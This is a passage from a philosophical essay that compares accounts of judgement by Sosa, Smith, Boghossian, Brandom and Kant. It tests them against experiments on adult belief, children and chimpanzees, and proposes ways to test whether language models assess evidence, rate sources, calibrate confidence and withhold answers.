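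On this account, trying to be competent matters even when a guesser's answers are just as good, because it affects when a person answers at all. If someone's safety depended on the letters, the man who was only guessing ought to say that he could not read them. Sosa compares this to a hunter's choice of which shots to take, which is a skill in addition to aiming well.

It can be hard to say how much competence judgement requires. Hinchman (2007), in *Judging as Inviting Self-Trust*, describes a hiker who has lost a trail under fallen leaves. In one version, he is a surveyor who has just been updating trail maps and can't stop applying the standards of his job. He sees that they are pointless on a walk but still can't bring himself to decide where the trail goes. In another, he is excited by good news and rushes off on his first hunch. Both seem to lack the hunter's skill, although they may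 read the ground equally well.

Luke's game of hide-and-seek also raises a difficulty for Sosa, because a small child may try to find his friend without any thought of his own competence. Sosa can say that the child has functional beliefs and that judgement develops later. This reply is consistent, but when children begin to judge would then depend on how much they must understand about competence, and people may reasonably disagree about that.

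A machine would have to give answers that are usually right and also withhold any answer that was likely to be right only by luck. The scoring used in training affects whether it learns to do this. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or no answer earns nothing, guessing can only help. If a wrong answer loses three points, a system whose probability of being right is *p* expects *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points from answering, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.75.

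A system trained in the second way might behave like a careful judge. But it could do so by comparing one number with a fixed threshold, which would not show that it was trying to be competent. A better test would be to give it a new reason to doubt its ability, such as the news that half of its reference book is out of date, and see whether it became more cautious only on the affected subjects.

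### Having a stake in the world

Brian Cantwell Smith sets the highest standard of the five. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he describes judgement as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". He contrasts it with *reckoning*, the manipulation of representations without any commitment to whether the world is as they represent it. He thinks AI systems reckon, often brilliantly, and that nothing in current approaches would lead them to judge.

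Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, sets out Smith's conditions for judgement. A system must direct itself towards reality and distinguish things from its representations of them. It must also distinguish what is actual from what is possible or impossible, and it must care about these distinctions because something is at stake for it. Smith doesn't claim that only human beings could meet these conditions.

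Smith argues that, without them, only the people who use a system connect its output with the world. When a program reports that a patient has pneumonia, a doctor understands that the report is about a real patient, and that it is wrong if it doesn't match the condition of the patient's lungs. The program doesn't understand this. Smith concludes that people should use such systems only where they are prepared to take responsibility for every step and every piece of data.

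Giannakidou and Mari (2024), in *The Human and the Mechanical*, apply a similar argument to ChatGPT. They hold that a person who judges whether something is true relies on evidence from the world and on her own preferences and private beliefs. For example, if someone tells her that it is raining, she can look out of the window. ChatGPT, they argue, has neither kind of basis, so it cannot form a judgement of truth and can only imitate one. They add that it cannot believe falsehoods or lie either.

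The argument's claim that models have no evidence from outside their training text is out of date, because models can now search the web, examine photographs and run programs to check their answers. Giannakidou and Mari could answer that this evidence reaches a model only as more data. But the light from the window reaches a person only as signals in her nerves, so they would need to explain what other difference between the model and the person matters. They also assume that a machine lacks language and reason by definition because it is inanimate, which a critic has no reason to accept.

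Pamuk objects that Smith's standard is highly idealised. People often make decisions without much ethical commitment, and Smith admits that public debate falls short of dispassionate judgement. He takes some comfort in people still criticising it for this, which shows that they have not forgotten the standard. Pamuk does not find this reassuring. If people often fail to use their capacity for judgement, merely having it is a weak reason to keep a person in charge of every important decision. She would want to know how often people and machines go wrong, and how bad the consequences are.

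She also suspects that such standards change as machines improve. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries people admired feats of mental arithmetic as signs of genius, but came to think of calculation as mindless once machines could do it. Not every moral theory requires the kind of engagement with the world that Smith describes. A utilitarian, who thinks that the right action is the one with the best consequences overall, might say that a machine with enough data could work out what to do without caring about anything.

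Smith can reply that an ideal may be worth having even if people seldom reach it, and Pamuk allows that his ideal may be a suitable standard for intelligence. But the two are partly answering different questions. Pamuk asks which decisions people should leave to machines, and these may include some that a system can make well by reckoning alone. Her point about idealisation matters more here. The driver needs no ethical commitment to work out where she is, and a criterion that most human judgements fail cannot distinguish her from the robot.

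A weaker version of Smith's idea, which does not require a machine to care, is more useful. The driver has a stake in being right because she wants to get home, and she accepts that her opinion of the landscape is wrong if it does not match what is there. The table-top robot also has a goal, but it cannot distinguish the cylinder from its own reading of it. To meet the weaker version, a machine would have to treat a failed prediction as a sign that its own picture of the world was wrong, and make an effort to correct it even when a convenient answer would have satisfied its users. To meet the full version, it would also have to care, and it is hard to say what would count as evidence of that.

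### Whether judgement requires consciousness

The word "consciousness" has at least two meanings, which the philosopher Ned Block distinguished. A state has *phenomenal consciousness* if there is something it feels like to be in it, as with pain. It has *access consciousness* if its content is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. A machine could plausibly have access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness.

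Boghossian's account makes the most direct claim of the five, limiting inference to reasoning that a person does consciously and voluntarily, even if quickly. He argues that if a conclusion simply came to her, then to be fully rational she would have to ask whether to accept it, and that she could answer only by going through the reasoning with no part of it hidden from her. McHugh and Way object in a note that the taking condition is supposed to cover all reasoning, not only the fully rational kind.

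Even Boghossian doesn't require reasoning to feel like anything. He points out that a person who looks around a room consciously accepts many claims about it without any special feeling, and he thinks taking is often like this. He accepts that his distinction is close to Block's, but hesitates to use Block's terms because they may imply more than he means. His argument therefore supports a requirement of awareness, but leaves open whether a being that felt nothing could meet it.

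Kant argues that judgement requires self-consciousness because a judgement must belong to a subject who can recognise it as hers. She must be able to think "I think" with each judgement, but she need not do so every time. Philosophers disagree about whether a being without feelings could have this ability. Sosa describes judgement as a conscious and intentional act, but his quiz show and eye test examples depend on what people are trying to do, not on how it feels.

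Brandom does not require phenomenal consciousness for judgement. He distinguishes *sentience*, the capacity to feel, which people share with cats, from *sapience*, the capacity to give and ask for reasons, and his account of judgement concerns sapience. Smith's conditions, as Pamuk describes them, don't explicitly include feeling either. If nothing can matter to a being that feels nothing, Smith's demand that a judge should care would require phenomenal consciousness. But that premise needs its own argument, since a person can be committed to finding out the truth on days when she feels very little about it.

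None of these philosophers argues directly that judgement requires phenomenal consciousness. Someone who thinks that machines cannot judge because they feel nothing needs a further premise, such as that only a feeling being can take, try or care. The accounts also differ in how far a tester could rely on a system's behaviour.

| Criterion | Test it suggests | Could behaviour alone settle it? |
|---|---|---|
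| Taking the premises to support the conclusion (Boghossian) | Change the system's assessment of the support while leaving the premises alone, and see whether the conclusion changes | No. The assessment must produce the conclusion, and Boghossian also requires awareness |
| Undertaking a commitment (Sellars and Brandom) | Challenge a claim, and see whether the system defends it or withdraws it along with what depended on it | Largely, if testers follow the system for long enough and agree on what counts as being bound |
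| Uniting representations in one self-conscious subject (Kant) | Give the system a reason to distrust one of its own sensors, and see whether it separates how things look to it from how they are | Partly. Behaviour can show that the system combines information, but is weaker evidence of self-consciousness |
| Trying to be right through competence (Sosa) | Give the system an unfamiliar reason to doubt its ability on one subject, and see whether it becomes more cautious there and not elsewhere | Not conclusively. A system could show the right caution without trying to be competent |
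| Having a stake in the world (Smith) | See whether the system corrects its picture of the world when a convenient error would serve it better | No for the full standard, since a system that cared about nothing might act in the same way |

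## Checking the criteria against adults, children and chimpanzees

A criterion for judgement is wrong if most adults fail it or a thermostat passes it. Responding to evidence is too low a standard, because a thermostat responds to evidence about the temperature of a room. Philosophers can more easily set the standard too high without noticing, because they tend to describe people at their best. Nobody is sure in advance whether young children and chimpanzees form judgements, so experiments on them show whether supporters of a criterion must accept that they do.

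### Whether adults believe a claim before they assess it

Descartes thought that a person can understand a claim without believing or disbelieving it. Spinoza thought that understanding a claim involves accepting it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. The two views predict the same result if the person has time to finish assessing the claim, so Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, interrupted people before they had finished.

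The experimenters told 35 students they would be learning words of Hopi, a Native American language, but the words were nonsense. A screen showed sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor", in most cases followed by the word "true" or "false". Sometimes a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after that word appeared, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. Later, the students answered questions on the computer about which sentences had been true.

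Without an interruption, the students correctly identified 55 per cent of the true sentences and 55 per cent of the false ones. With an interruption, they correctly identified 58 per cent of the true sentences but only 35 per cent of the false ones. Spinoza's view predicts this. If people accept every sentence at first, an interruption can stop them from rejecting false sentences, but it does not make them worse at identifying true ones.

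In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone found a similar effect on decisions. People read crime reports that included statements labelled as false, then recommended prison sentences. Some also had to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers. According to Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays about reasoning, these distracted readers recommended an average of 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime and nearly twice as long when they made it seem worse. For readers without the digit task, the averages were 6.03 and 7.03 years.

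Later experiments make it doubtful that people accept everything they understand. Learning that a twyrin is not a doctor tells someone almost nothing, so she may only be able to remember it as the sentence with "false" attached. But learning that a man does not own a television suggests something about him. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not: On the Possibility of Suspending Belief*, showed 20 students statements of both kinds about people in photographs. Interruptions made the students more likely to remember false statements as true, but only when learning that a statement was false told them little.

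In a second experiment, 16 students read statements, such as that someone thinks things turn out for the best, and then had to recognise a related word, such as "optimist". On average they took 626 milliseconds when the screen had marked the statement as true, 721 when it had marked it as false, and 698 when it had not yet marked it as either. If people automatically believed the unmarked statements, they should have recognised the word as quickly as they did after statements marked true.

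Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Plausibility matters*, repeated the Hopi experiment with an analysis plan fixed in advance and varied how plausible the statements were. The bias towards "true" did not hold for implausible statements, which people seemed to treat as false from the start. This is hard to reconcile with Mandelbaum's (2014) Spinozan view that a person's existing beliefs do not influence the first stage of forming a new one.

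Guessing may also explain some of the original result. *Processing of veracity cues* describes work by Street and Kingstone, who found the bias towards "true" only when people could not answer "unsure". Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. Their 208 participants read claims about invented brands, many with a badge marking them as true or false. Participants remembered the "true" and "false" badges about equally well. They should have remembered the "false" badges better if people mark only false claims in memory, as Spinoza's view implies. But nobody interrupted these participants, so the result is better evidence of how people store an assessment than of what they believe while reading.

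Defenders of Spinoza's view can point to the prison sentences, which reflect more than memory errors. *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical* argues that information people accept while distracted acts as belief because they later use it as a premise. That seems right in some cases. The evidence supports the conclusion that distracted people often lose track of a warning that a claim is false and then rely on the claim, but it doesn't show that people believe whatever they understand.

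Even if adults at first accepted every claim they read, that would not show that they never judge. A reader who accepts a claim and then rejects it because she sees how weak its support is has made a judgement. So a criterion for judgement should not require assessment to come before belief. Likewise, a language model that at first goes along with a false claim in its prompt may still be capable of judgement.

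### How sticky judgement can be

McGeer and Pettit collect findings about human bias to support their claim that judgement is sticky. Research on bias shows that people look harder for evidence that fits what they already think, and that one vivid story can outweigh statistics about thousands of cases. A person may also keep believing she is good at a task after learning that her high score was made up.

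The news about her score is a *defeater*, which is information that weakens the support a piece of evidence gives without supporting a rival conclusion. It removes her reason for thinking that she is good at the task, but does not show that she is bad at it. If judgement required people always to respond to defeaters, many adults would not qualify as forming judgements.

A more reasonable requirement is that assessing the evidence makes a difference often enough to show up in comparisons. A woman who is slow to give up her flattering belief may still be more likely to give it up than someone who never learned that the score was invented. Likewise, a single case of a machine keeping or retracting an answer in the face of contrary evidence does not show whether it has the capacity to judge.

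### When children and apes look again

O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues (2022), in *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, tested what apes and children do when two equally good pieces of evidence conflict. In the first study, 18 great apes, 64 three-year-olds and 66 five-year-olds looked through windows into two boxes. Each box held a reward, and one reward looked bigger. After the participant chose a box, the experimenter turned both boxes to reveal a second pair of windows. In some trials, lenses in the windows now made the other reward look bigger. The participant could then choose again immediately or first peek into the boxes from above.

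Overall, participants peeked more often when the two views conflicted. The apes and five-year-olds seem to account for this, since the three-year-olds peeked slightly more when the views agreed. But a test found no significant difference between the groups, so this study alone is weak evidence that three-year-olds and apes differ. In his review of Pettit's book, O'Madagain makes the stronger claim that the apes sought more information significantly more often than the three-year-olds did.

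In the second study, 17 apes, 72 three-year-olds and 42 five-year-olds watched an experimenter put a reward in one of two boxes. Through a trick, a partner then saw a reward in the other box and chose that one. Children of both ages peeked more often when the partner disagreed than when the partner agreed, but the apes largely ignored the disagreement. When the researchers combined the studies, they did find a significant difference between the groups. The apes were more sensitive to conflicting sights than to a partner who disagreed, while the three-year-olds were more sensitive to the partner.

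The researchers checked that the apes had been paying attention to their partners. When apes had no information and could see that their partner did, they followed the partner's choice 63 per cent of the time, which showed that they were paying attention. Three-year-olds followed the partner 88 per cent of the time and five-year-olds 91 per cent, so the apes apparently treated a partner's choice as a much weaker clue than the children did. When the apes could choose whether to look again, they had also seen the reward go into the box themselves, so it may have been sensible not to look.

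### What chimpanzees do with stronger clues and worthless ones

Looking again shows that an animal is unsure, but not whether it can tell good evidence from bad. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* by giving chimpanzees clues of different strengths about which of two boxes held food. A strong clue might be a view of the food, and a weak one the sound of something rattling when the experimenter shook the box (Utrecht University, *Not only humans, but chimpanzees too are rational*). Each chimpanzee chose a box after the first clue, received a second clue favouring the other box, and chose again.

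*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes two experiments of this kind with 15 chimpanzees. It reports that in both experiments the animals were significantly more likely to switch when the weak clue came first than when the strong clue did.

Arithmetic shows why this is the right response. Suppose the food is equally likely to be in either box, so the odds are 1 to 1. Call a rattle a 4-to-1 clue if it is four times as likely when the food is in the rattling box as when it is in the other. After the rattle, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of that box, a probability of 4/5, or 0.80. If the chimpanzee then gets a 9-to-1 clue for the other box, the odds for the first box become 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or 0.31, and the chimpanzee should switch. If the stronger clue had come first, the odds for the box it favoured would have been 9 to 1, then 9 to 4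 after the weaker clue for the other box. The probability would still be 0.69, so the chimpanzee should stay with its choice.

A defeater instead removes the support for the first box without adding any for the other. If the chimpanzee has heard the rattle and then learns that it was worthless as a clue, the odds return to 1 to 1. The probability that the first box holds the food falls from 0.80 to 0.50, and the probability for the other box rises to match. A rational chimpanzee may then stay or switch, so researchers should expect a defeater to make chimpanzees switch more often, but not every time.

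The researchers tested 22 chimpanzees with two kinds of defeaters. In one version, a chimpanzee chose a box because it seemed to see food through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it or, for comparison, a transparent screen with no picture. In the other version, the chimpanzee chose a box that rattled, and the experimenter revealed either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. The chimpanzees switched significantly more often after the picture and the stone than after the transparent screen and the leaf, with no sign that the effect differed between sights and sounds.

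The leaf is an especially useful comparison because it should also have put the chimpanzees off if they were avoiding any box that turned out to contain something inedible. The picture is less conclusive, because an animal might treat a false apple as a direct sign that there is no real one, and the transparent screen does not rule this out.

A further experiment suggests that chimpanzees can also weigh what others know. A competitor chose the opposite box, and the chimpanzee could see whether the competitor had any evidence. The 22 chimpanzees changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they had it. The result was only just significant (*p* = 0.043, against the usual threshold of 0.05), so the experiment needs repeating. But it suggests that the apes in O'Madagain and colleagues' study may have ignored their partners because of what they had seen themselves,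 not because they cannot learn from disagreement.

### Whether the apes think about their evidence

According to O'Madagain, these results both support and undermine Pettit's account of language. The three-year-olds looked again when somebody disagreed with them but not when their own observations conflicted, which is what we would expect if children learn to judge under social pressure. But the apes looked again even though they had no language and nobody to argue with. He concludes that there may be more than one route to judgement, and that one of them does not need conversation.

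If the apes were judging, then McGeer and Pettit's claim that creatures without language do not judge is false. O'Madagain quotes Pettit's description of judgement as seeking evidence "intentionally with a view to updating or confirming our beliefs". An ape that peeks into a box does so on purpose, but it is less clear whether the ape wants to check a belief or only to get the bigger reward.

Schleihauf and colleagues think that the chimpanzees' choices depended on "explicit representation and weighing of evidence". Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that changing one's mind when a reason is defeated is evidence of being aware of why one holds a belief. Engelmann (2025), the senior researcher on the study, similarly concluded in a series of posts that the chimpanzees represent the *evidential relation*, which he describes as the causal connection between evidence and hypothesis.

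The experiments with strong and weak clues do not establish this. A device could give each kind of clue a fixed weight, add up the weights for each box, and choose the box with the higher total. It would switch boxes or keep its first choice in the right cases without any idea of why sights are better clues than sounds.

Such a device would also behave much like O'Madagain and colleagues' apes. If each view of the rewards is a 4-to-1 clue, two views that agree give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94, while two that conflict give 0.50. A device that peeked whenever the probability was too low would therefore peek more often after a conflict. O'Madagain and colleagues found that when the views conflicted, participants were more likely to look first into the box that the new view did not favour. They reasonably take this to show that participants had not forgotten the earlier view, but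 a running total preserves the earlier view too. The device would usually start with the favoured box when the views agreed, and neither box would be favoured when they conflicted.

The defeater experiment is harder to explain, because a fixed weight for rattles would not change when a stone appeared. But a system could handle the stone if it had a model of what makes boxes rattle. Suppose food and stones always make a box rattle, nothing else does, and one box in four contains a stone, whether or not it also contains food. The box with the food is then four times as likely to rattle as the box without it, so a rattle raises the probability that a box has the food from 0.50 to 0.80. If a stone turns up in the rattling box, the probability returns to 0.50, because the box would have rattled with or without food. If a leaf turns up instead, the probability stays at 0.80, because a leaf doesn't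 make a box rattle.

A short computer program could do this calculation. It would represent the causal connection that Engelmann describes, but its beliefs would all be about boxes, food, stones and noises, not about whether a claim was well supported. So the chimpanzees may well represent how their clues arise without having the meta-propositional attitudes that McGeer and Pettit require.

A simpler explanation is that apes may be responding to a feeling. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* mentions Carruthers and Williams's view that apes monitor feelings such as uncertainty and effort, not their own beliefs. It argues instead that apes can sometimes work out that they are uncertain because they lack a piece of information, and then go and get it. O'Madagain and colleagues similarly point out that their apes looked exactly where the answer was rather than searching at random.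 However, in their warm-up trials, the apes could not see through the boxes' windows and had to peek from above to find the reward, and the researchers excluded any ape that did not peek. An ape could have learned from this to peek whenever it felt unsure. Such a feeling would less easily explain why a stone changed the chimpanzees' choices more than a leaf did.

McGeer and Pettit's supporters can't dismiss the chimpanzees too quickly, though, because much of the lost driver's thinking resembles the program's. She relies less on the tower because she remembers that the town has two churches with similar towers. This is a belief about churches, just as the program's beliefs are about stones. If using such a belief is enough to make her response a judgement, the chimpanzees may be judging too. Otherwise, McGeer and Pettit's supporters have to identify something else she does, such as asking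 whether the tower is good evidence, and show that it affects what she concludes.

### What each criterion has to give up or explain

McGeer and Pettit could accept that the chimpanzees judge and give up the premise that only sentences allow a creature to attend to claims. Or they could keep the premise and explain the driver's advantage by the range of doubts she can deal with. She can respond to a rumour about a flood or a suspicion that her map is a forgery, whereas the chimpanzees have shown they can respond to a few kinds of defeater involving boxes of food. This second reply is reasonable, but it makes judgement a matter of degree and grants the chimpanzees some of it. The three-year-olds also raise a difficulty, because they could talk but gave no clear sign of checking when their own observations conflicted. So language does not automatically bring the habit of checking evidence,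 in children or in machines.

Boghossian has to decide whether a chimpanzee can take a rattle to support the conclusion that there is food in a box. If it can, then taking something to support a conclusion does not require a concept of support, which fits his doubts about whether Luke, the child playing hide-and-seek, has one. Otherwise, he needs another explanation of why the chimpanzee's choice changes when the rattle no longer supports the conclusion. The chimpanzee's behaviour does not look like the depressive's habit of drifting from one thought to another. His requirement that premises lead to a conclusion *because* the person takes them to support it is also hard to check in adults, who are often mistaken about their own reasons.

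Brandom's account excludes the apes, since nobody can hold an ape to a claim or ask it for a reason. The apes are not very similar to the parrot that squawks "red", to which he might compare them. A parrot with only that training would squawk at a white wall under a red light, and would keep squawking after somebody pointed out the lamp. The chimpanzees, by contrast, responded when the experimenter revealed what lay behind a misleading sight. Brandom therefore needs to explain how an animal can distinguish good reasons from bad ones without being able to have reasons. The results for three-year-olds suit him better, because another child's disagreement prompted them to check.

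The difficulty for a Kantian is the requirement of self-consciousness. The chimpanzees combined sights and sounds from different moments into a view of where one piece of food was. That meets part of Kant's requirement, but a system that keeps a running total could do as much without being aware of itself. A Kantian who denies that the chimpanzees judge has to explain what the ability to think "I think" would add to their choices, and how anyone could detect that ability in a creature that cannot report it.

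The apes come closest to meeting Sosa's criterion when they delay a choice until they have looked again, much as his hunter declines a doubtful shot. But Sosa requires an attempt to be right through competence, and an ape may only be trying to get more food. People have practical goals too, so the ape's hunger doesn't rule out that it is also trying to be right. Testing this would require a case in which the two aims lead to different behaviour.

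Of Smith's demands, apes most easily meet the one that something be at stake for the judge, since they want the food and go without it if they are wrong. The demand for ethical commitment and dispassionate thought excludes them, along with the distracted readers who recommended longer prison sentences because of statements marked as false. Smith can keep that demand as an ideal, but he cannot then use it to separate creatures that judge from those that do not.

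## Testing whether a model can assess evidence and withhold judgement

Researchers can ask a language model, but not a chimpanzee, whether a rattle is good evidence that a box contains food. They can also ask it whether a claim is true, who believes it, how reliable a source is, and whether there is enough evidence to settle the matter. But models have learned from huge amounts of text in which people discuss these things, so a model may answer well because it has memorised the case or imitates the way careful people write. It may also answer badly because it interpreted the question differently than the researchers intended.

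### Telling what someone believes from what is true

A judge must be able to consider a claim without accepting it. One sign of this ability is recognising that someone else believes a claim she knows to be false. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues tested models for this in *Belief in the Machine* (2024) and published a larger study of 24 models in 2025. Their test, KaBLE, has 13,000 questions based on 1,000 sentences about subjects such as history and medicine. Half the sentences are true, and the researchers created the false half by changing details of true sentences.

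In one task, a user writes "I believe that", followed by a true or false sentence, and then asks whether she believes it. The right answer is always yes. Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief* that GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2 per cent of the time when the sentence was true and 64.4 per cent when it was false. DeepSeek R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent. James Zou, the senior researcher, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). If he tells ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10 per cent of their brains and then asks what fraction he believes they use, it explains that the idea is a myth and does not acknowledge his belief. Zou concludes that models lack a complete or consistent picture of the person they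 are talking to.

However, other results from the same study suggest that the models had some grasp of false belief. Newer models recognised other people's false beliefs, such as those of James or Mary, 95 per cent of the time, compared with 62.6 per cent for false beliefs in statements beginning with "I". According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), these models were only 1.6 per cent less accurate on other people's false beliefs than on their true ones.

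In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) looked for an explanation by giving the belief task to ten open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, with 18 different phrases in place of "I believe". On average, accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true sentences than for false ones with "I believe", and 50 points higher with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points *lower* for true sentences. A model would make these mistakes if it answered whether the sentence deserved doubt instead of whether the user doubted it.

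Nguyen and Salim tested this explanation by adding an instruction. When they told the models not to check the facts, accuracy on false sentences rose from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent, averaged over four phrases such as "I think" and "I am certain". When they told the models to check the facts, accuracy instead fell to 37.2 per cent. The models could do the task much better than their first scores suggested, but they tended to check the facts instead. The researchers did not test the leading closed models or conversations of more than one turn.

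A poor score on this task is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot judge. A model that compares the user's sentence with what it knows may be closer to judging than one that answers correctly, because the easiest way to answer correctly is to repeat what the user said. Nguyen and Salim classified a sample of written reasoning, and about 17 per cent of it did little more than repeat the user. A good score shows that a model can report a claim without endorsing it, but not that it can assess the claim.

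Small changes of wording can make the results hard to interpret. Dolan reports that the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B on false beliefs fell from 94.2 to 63.6 per cent when the question was worded "Do I *really* believe ...?" Dolan takes this as a sign that models may be matching superficial patterns. That may be right, but in ordinary conversation "Do I really believe that?" often invites someone to express doubt, so part of the drop could come from a reasonable reading of the question.

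A better test uses the difference between believing and knowing. People can believe falsehoods but cannot know them, and Suzgun and colleagues found that models rarely pointed this out when a user claimed to know something false. A tester could put the same false sentence after "I believe" and after "I know". The model should agree that the user believes it but deny that the user knows it. A model that only repeated the user's words would wrongly accept the claim to knowledge, while one that only checked the fact would wrongly deny the belief.

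### Rating sources and arguments

Tests with news sites come closer to measuring whether a model can assess the quality of evidence. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the text of 2,286 news sites' home pages and asked them to classify each site as reliable or unreliable. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, whose experts assess news sites by fixed rules. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 per cent of the sites it rated unreliable. They did worse on the sites it rated reliable, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick labelled about a third of these unreliable. Models were more likely to make this mistake if the site leaned right politically. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to associate some of the language on these sites with misinformation.

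They then gave models only the web address of each site. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78, compared with 0.86 when it could read the home page, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 without the page and 0.79 with it. The scale runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed sites and false alarms. Without the page, the models must have relied on what they had learned about the sites in training or could infer from the names. People also rely on a newspaper's reputation, often sensibly, but these results mean that a model could do well in the main experiment while hardly assessing the page.

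Loru and colleagues also compared a system of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents with 50 non-expert Italian adults. Both chose five criteria from a list of six, ranked them, read a site's home page and up to two articles, and then classified the site. On the 27 sites that both could assess, the Gemini system identified every unreliable site but also classified many reliable ones as unreliable. The people's classifications showed no meaningful agreement with NewsGuard's. Almost all the people and models ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the people tended to give more weight to manipulative language and professional writing, while the models tended to give more weight to whether a site disclosed its owners.

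The researchers suggest that people ranked accuracy first because they had thought about the content, whereas models did so because of associations between words. But the researchers had much the same evidence for both groups, a ranking, and did not directly observe how either group arrived at it. People's interest in style could just as easily suggest that people were the ones relying on superficial features. Agreement with experts can't be the test of judgement here either, because by that test the models would pass and the 50 adults would fail.

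In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make a more general case against models, without new experiments. They divide human judgement into seven stages, which include perceiving a situation, reasoning about causes and checking for errors, and argue that models do something quite different at each stage. They use the word *epistemia* for the replacement of evidence evaluation by plausible language. They warn that researchers who test only a model's answers can mistake skill with language for skill in assessing evidence. Loru and colleagues' experiment with web addresses shows that this mistake is a real danger.

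But they also hold that epistemia persists when a model's answers are accurate and its confidence is appropriate. If so, no test score could count against their view, and they would need to support it by showing what happens inside models. They mainly argue that models are built to predict text, but Herrmann and Levinstein's reply applies here too, since a network might get better at predicting text by representing the world.

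Information about a source should sometimes be ignored. For example, whether a comment on a news story contains a logical fallacy doesn't depend on who wrote it. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people and three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) rated how logical the same comments were. Some saw a label stating that a human, an AI or both together had written the comments. The labels biased the people more than the models. This is a good result for the models, but a system that always ignored sources would do equally well. The same models would also have to give weight to a source when it matters, for example by trusting a surveyor more than a passer-by about whether a bridge is safe. Schuster and colleagues found that models can fail to take account of such differences when the less credible claim appears twice.

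A tester could invent the news sites so that models cannot rely on reputation. She could also separate the quality of the evidence from the quality of the prose by writing one polished report based on a rumour and one clumsy report based on public records. A model that preferred the clumsy report would be responding to something other than polished prose. Making several such pairs would still help, since the model might have learned to associate the phrase "public records" with reliability.

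### Whether confidence matches accuracy

Someone who assesses evidence well should be more confident when the evidence is stronger. Researchers often study *calibration*, the match between confidence and accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days when she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for other percentages. Researchers can measure a model's confidence by the probability that the network assigns to an answer or by asking the model to state how confident it is, and the two numbers can differ.

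OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4 are a well-known early example. After the first stage of training, on text, the probabilities the network gave to multiple-choice options closely matched its accuracy, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning, which rewards some responses over others. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why the first stage tends to produce good calibration. If a network systematically gave too much probability to some group of texts, reducing all those probabilities would improve its training score, so training tends to remove the mismatch. This is much like the coin example, where small automatic corrections brought the probability of heads close to the true frequency, and it means that good calibration can arise without any beliefs about evidence.

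A forecaster can be well calibrated without considering the evidence at hand. If it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated without checking that day's conditions. Averages can also hide large errors. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.8 for each of 100 medical answers and 100 historical ones, and gets 60 of the medical answers and all of the historical ones right. Overall it is right 80 per cent of the time, which matches its stated confidence, but a patient who relied on that confidence would trust the medical answers too much.

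Testers need to examine each subject separately and check that a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A more informative test of judgement is to change the evidence on a single question and see whether the model's confidence changes by a suitable amount.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues think that models "lack metacognition entirely", meaning that they don't monitor their own thinking at all. When a model writes that it isn't sure, they regard this as a way of using language, not as a sign of internal uncertainty. People can test this claim. If models wrote "I'm not sure" only because it sounded right, the phrase might be unrelated to whether the answer was correct. Kalai and colleagues mention earlier findings that a model's activations, and its replies to questions, can help predict its accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with a complete lack of internal signs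 of uncertainty, though a system could have such signs without having beliefs about them.

### How confident a model should be before it answers

Even with perfectly calibrated confidence, a system still has to decide when to answer. On Pettit's account, that decision also depends on the stakes, as it did for the driver deciding whether to stop and check her road. A model faces the same problem when a scoring rule penalises wrong answers.

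The three-point penalty discussed in connection with Sosa gave a threshold of 0.75. More generally, if a wrong answer loses *k* points, a model with a credence of *p* has an expected score of *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) from answering, so it should answer only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 0.5, and a model with a credence of 0.8 should answer because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. With a penalty of 9, the threshold is 0.9, and the same model should withhold its answer because its expected score would be 0.8 − 1.8, or −1.

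A model with a credence of 0.55 and one with a credence of 0.99 should both answer when the penalty is 1, so the tester can't tell them apart. She can learn more by raising the penalty. If a model answers a question when the penalty is 3 but not when it is 9, it is behaving as if its credence were between 0.75 and 0.9. She can then check whether the model states a similar confidence when asked, and whether the answers it drops first are the ones most likely to be wrong. If a model answers fewer questions as the penalty rises but doesn't choose which ones to drop, it has only learned to be more cautious when penalties are higher.

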